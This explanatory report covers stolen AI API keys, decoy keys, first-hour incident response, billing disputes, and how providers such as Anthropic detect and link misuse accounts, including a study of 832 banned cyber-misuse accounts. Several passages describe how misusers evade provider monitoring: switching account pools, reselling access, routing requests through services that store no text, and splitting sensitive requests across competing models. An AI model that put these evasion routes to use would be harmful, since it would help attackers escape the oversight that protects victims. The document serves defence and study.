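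Google's automated systems suspended that project shortly after the spike, but customers can't count on such a quick response. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, the owner of a small Brazilian tyre shop reports that an automated warning came two hours after the attack. The billing data took ten hours to appear, and the bill was about $14,000. Alarms should therefore use request counts wherever the provider supplies them promptly, with billing figures as a backup.

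### Decoy keys

Researchers leave decoy keys in public to study thieves, and a company can put them among its private files to detect break-ins. No legitimate program uses a decoy key, so anyone who tries one has almost certainly accessed those files without permission. The main exceptions are curious employees and the company's own security software.

The company should put a different decoy in each place that holds real keys, such as the build server and each developer's laptop. The alarm then shows which place the intruder reached, so the company can replace every real key stored there before anyone misuses it. The alarm may come very early, since thieves have tested decoy credentials within ten seconds of taking them.

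A company can use a cloud credential with no permissions as a decoy. If its AI provider can't issue a key like that, the company can create an ordinary key in an empty project, set the lowest spending limit available and have any request trigger an alarm. The key must not give access to anything else, or an attacker could use it to get in.

A decoy key won't expose a thief who takes only the real key or recognises the fake one. Decoys are also hard to place with suppliers, but the shop can get some of the same benefit by giving each supplier its own real key. If someone misuses one, the shop knows which supplier probably lost it.

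### The first hour

Once the shop has good reason to think that someone has stolen its key, it should take these steps in order:

1. Revoke the key. The assistant may stop working for a while, but that usually costs less than letting the theft continue. Staff should create the replacement on a computer that they know is clean. Anthropic describes malware that stayed on victims' machines after they reset their credentials and sent the thieves each new login session.
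2. Look for credentials that the intruder created. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, made new cloud keys and forged login sessions so that they could stay after the victim replaced the original credential.
3. Restore the settings and turn logging back on. Staff should first save a copy of the altered settings as evidence, then check the permissions, limits, filters and enabled models against a list they trust. Backups need checking too, because the hacktivist had tampered with one victim's backups in a way that would have reinfected the system.
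4. Preserve the evidence. Staff should export the usage records and logs before any automatic deletion, and write down the time of each step they take.
5. Tell the provider. The report should give the key's identifier, the times and any unfamiliar addresses. Otherwise the provider may take the shop for the offender and suspend it.
6. Dispute the charges. The shop should open a billing case the same day and attach the comparison between its own records and the provider's.

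Revoking the key comes first because charges add up quickly, but the search in step 2 can matter more. In one case, ShinyHunters affiliates used a single stolen developer token to take full control of the victim's cloud in about three hours. If the theft is older than that, the shop should check everything in its cloud account as well as its AI keys. It also has to find out how the key leaked, or the replacement may leak the same way. If the intruder reached shoppers' personal data, the shop may be legally required to report that too.

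### Who has paid

The customer is billed for usage on a stolen key and has to persuade the provider to reduce the charge. In *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, Maruccia reports on three developers in Mexico whose AI costs rose about 455-fold in two days. They say Google offered them no adjustment.

Another customer had a case open for more than two months over a bill of about $19,000, according to their post *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*. The key dated from 2018, years before Gemini existed, and was meant for Google Maps. The customer argues that Google caused the problem by letting an old key access a new and much more expensive service. The owner of the tyre shop makes a similar argument and also filed a dispute with the bank. The dispute may help recover the money, but a customer who withholds payment could lose service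 while the provider investigates.

Some customers seem to do better. The owner of the idle prototype mentions others with the same kind of leak who got helpful responses from Google's staff. None of these accounts reports a final settlement, and people with an unresolved dispute have more reason to post than people who got a refund, so we can't tell from them how often providers forgive such charges. Still, they show that a small business should be ready to carry a large bill for months.

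### How providers connect requests and accounts

A provider can compare requests across many sessions and customers, which the shop can't do. This matters most when every request looks harmless. Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese studio that built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with characters run by Claude, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people. The model's instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. Anthropic saw the scale and purpose only when it looked at the operation as a whole.

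In another case, someone used Claude to buy equipment for Russian government and defence customers. Anthropic calls the requests for price quotes and lists of suppliers "individually mundane". But the same person revealed the purpose of these requests by having Claude write briefings that described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

Blocked requests can also lead to an investigation. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous, along with every related exchange. Anthropic still investigated, partly because the research was to take place at a military institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models from countries where Anthropic doesn't sell them.

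Anthropic links accounts using metadata, the information about a request other than its text. One account had a randomly generated email address, and its operators logged in through the same intermediary servers as a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. They were reselling access to more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

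Anthropic tries to trace fraudulent accounts to an organisation so that it can ban them together, but the organisation may have other accounts ready. According to Anthropic, operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba collected more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 and used Claude's answers to train Alibaba's models. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the operators quickly moved to a second. Some accounts in the pools also carried requests from two other companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so requests sent through the same account don't necessarily come from the same company.

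An identity check is a milder response than a ban. When Anthropic detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require users to prove who they are, and it bans those who fail. An honest customer can pass and keep working. The check is less useful against a stolen key because the account's real owner can pass it, though the request may alert the owner that something is wrong.

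Attackers can easily replace fraudulent accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who register accounts automatically, use up the free trials and then switch to new accounts. Google disables the malicious accounts it finds. The report also describes PromptSpy, Android malware that used Gemini to operate the victim's screen. Its makers could send it a new Gemini key at any time, so cancelling one key wouldn't have disabled it for long.

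### What 832 banned accounts can show

Most of these cases are unusual, and Anthropic chose them because they were notable. A broader study covers 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, summarised what each account had done and matched the actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which in outline is

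$$R = T + M + I$$

where $T$ rates the threat posed by the person, $M$ the model's contribution and $I$ the actual or possible impact. Many traditional risk formulas multiply their factors instead. Under such a formula, someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would score zero. With addition, the account still gets a score that reflects the malware.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 560 accounts (67%) used Claude to write malware, the most common use. Only 54 accounts used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network, but those had some of the highest risk scores. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

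The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to how dangerous it was. The espionage group that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it had an AI agent carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help. A monitoring system that only counts suspicious techniques would rank some of the most dangerous users too low.

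The study is much weaker evidence about misuse in general, because it covers only accounts that Anthropic caught. It can't show how many others escaped or whether they were more dangerous. Guru and colleagues also included only accounts with enough detail to map, which probably overrepresents people who did a lot or hid it badly. Misuse of stolen keys may be underrepresented too, since a provider has good reason to cancel a victim's key without banning the victim.

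Better detection could even produce the whole rise in risk. Suppose that 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk attackers use the service in each half of the year, so that nothing about the attackers changes:

| | Low-risk accounts caught | Higher-risk accounts caught | Higher-risk share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 500 | 250 | 33% |
| Second half | 500 | 636 | 56% |

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the provider's improved detection may explain part of the increase in higher-risk accounts. They also saw requests shift from phishing to work inside networks that attackers had already entered. This makes a real change more likely, though better detection of such work would produce the same shift.

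### Where monitoring falls short

Some limits on detecting misuse come from privacy promises that providers make to legitimate customers. The platform that served the life scientists sent their requests through a service that stored no text, so Anthropic had little to examine afterwards. Anthropic argues that providers need to retain some data to catch misuse of the most capable models in biology. The case supports that argument, but storing more text means a break-in can expose more of it, and most of that text belongs to people who have done nothing wrong.

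Misuse can also be spread over several companies, much as a single request can be divided into parts. The same platform's developer added a feature that sent biology requests to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic might therefore see only the harmless requests, and the competitor only the sensitive ones. The dating apps likewise used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies.

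If a provider acts on weaker evidence, it cuts off more innocent customers, including victims of key theft. It can limit the harm by cancelling only the suspicious key, which keeps the customer's other programs working if they use separate keys.

Monitoring often detects misuse too late to prevent harm. One customer of the reseller with the randomly generated address had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the research aimed to weaken a virus, although Anthropic considers the same knowledge useful for strengthening one. Banning the account afterwards couldn't recover the document. The hacktivist was active for a month and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets in that time.

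### Resold access in late 2026

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a warning about attacks by AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen such attacks increase since September. The attackers combine automated hacking tools, many originally built to test defences, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Organisations in several sectors have reported incidents. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes effects ranging from outages to attackers taking over systems.

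The warning shows that a national agency now considers attacks using resold access widespread enough to justify a public alert. It gives no number of attacks and groups resellers with open models, so readers can't tell from it how much of the rise depends on stolen keys. The distinction matters because a hosted provider's monitoring can catch attackers who go through resellers, but not those who use open models.

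The NCSC's most encouraging finding for defenders is that these attacks leave plenty of traces in the victim's logs, because the tools try many weaknesses in quick succession. The agency warns that future tools may leave fewer traces. It also says that attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

### Sharing information and going to court

Providers can partly overcome the split between companies by sharing what they find. After investigating the dating apps, Anthropic gave details to the other AI companies whose models the studio had used, and to Apple and Google, which run the app stores. Outsiders can also help. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from a group that investigates the Wagner mercenaries.

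Governments have also begun to share warnings. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* mentions a joint advisory from the same week in which the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese companies of systematically copying American models. A public accusation alerts other providers but does not itself shut down any accounts.

Companies have to share information about misuse quickly for it to be useful. When Anthropic finished investigating the life scientists' platform in May 2026, it banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the network that carried the requests, and informed other AI companies and the authorities. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the platform's users were still reaching Claude through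 services that stored no text.

Legal action is slower, but a court can order the seizure of a website, as one did in the Storm-2139 case, or make another company hand over its records, which a provider can't do. It works best when the people responsible or their servers are within the jurisdiction of a court that will act. Anthropic can ban an account wherever its user lives, but that user may already have another one.
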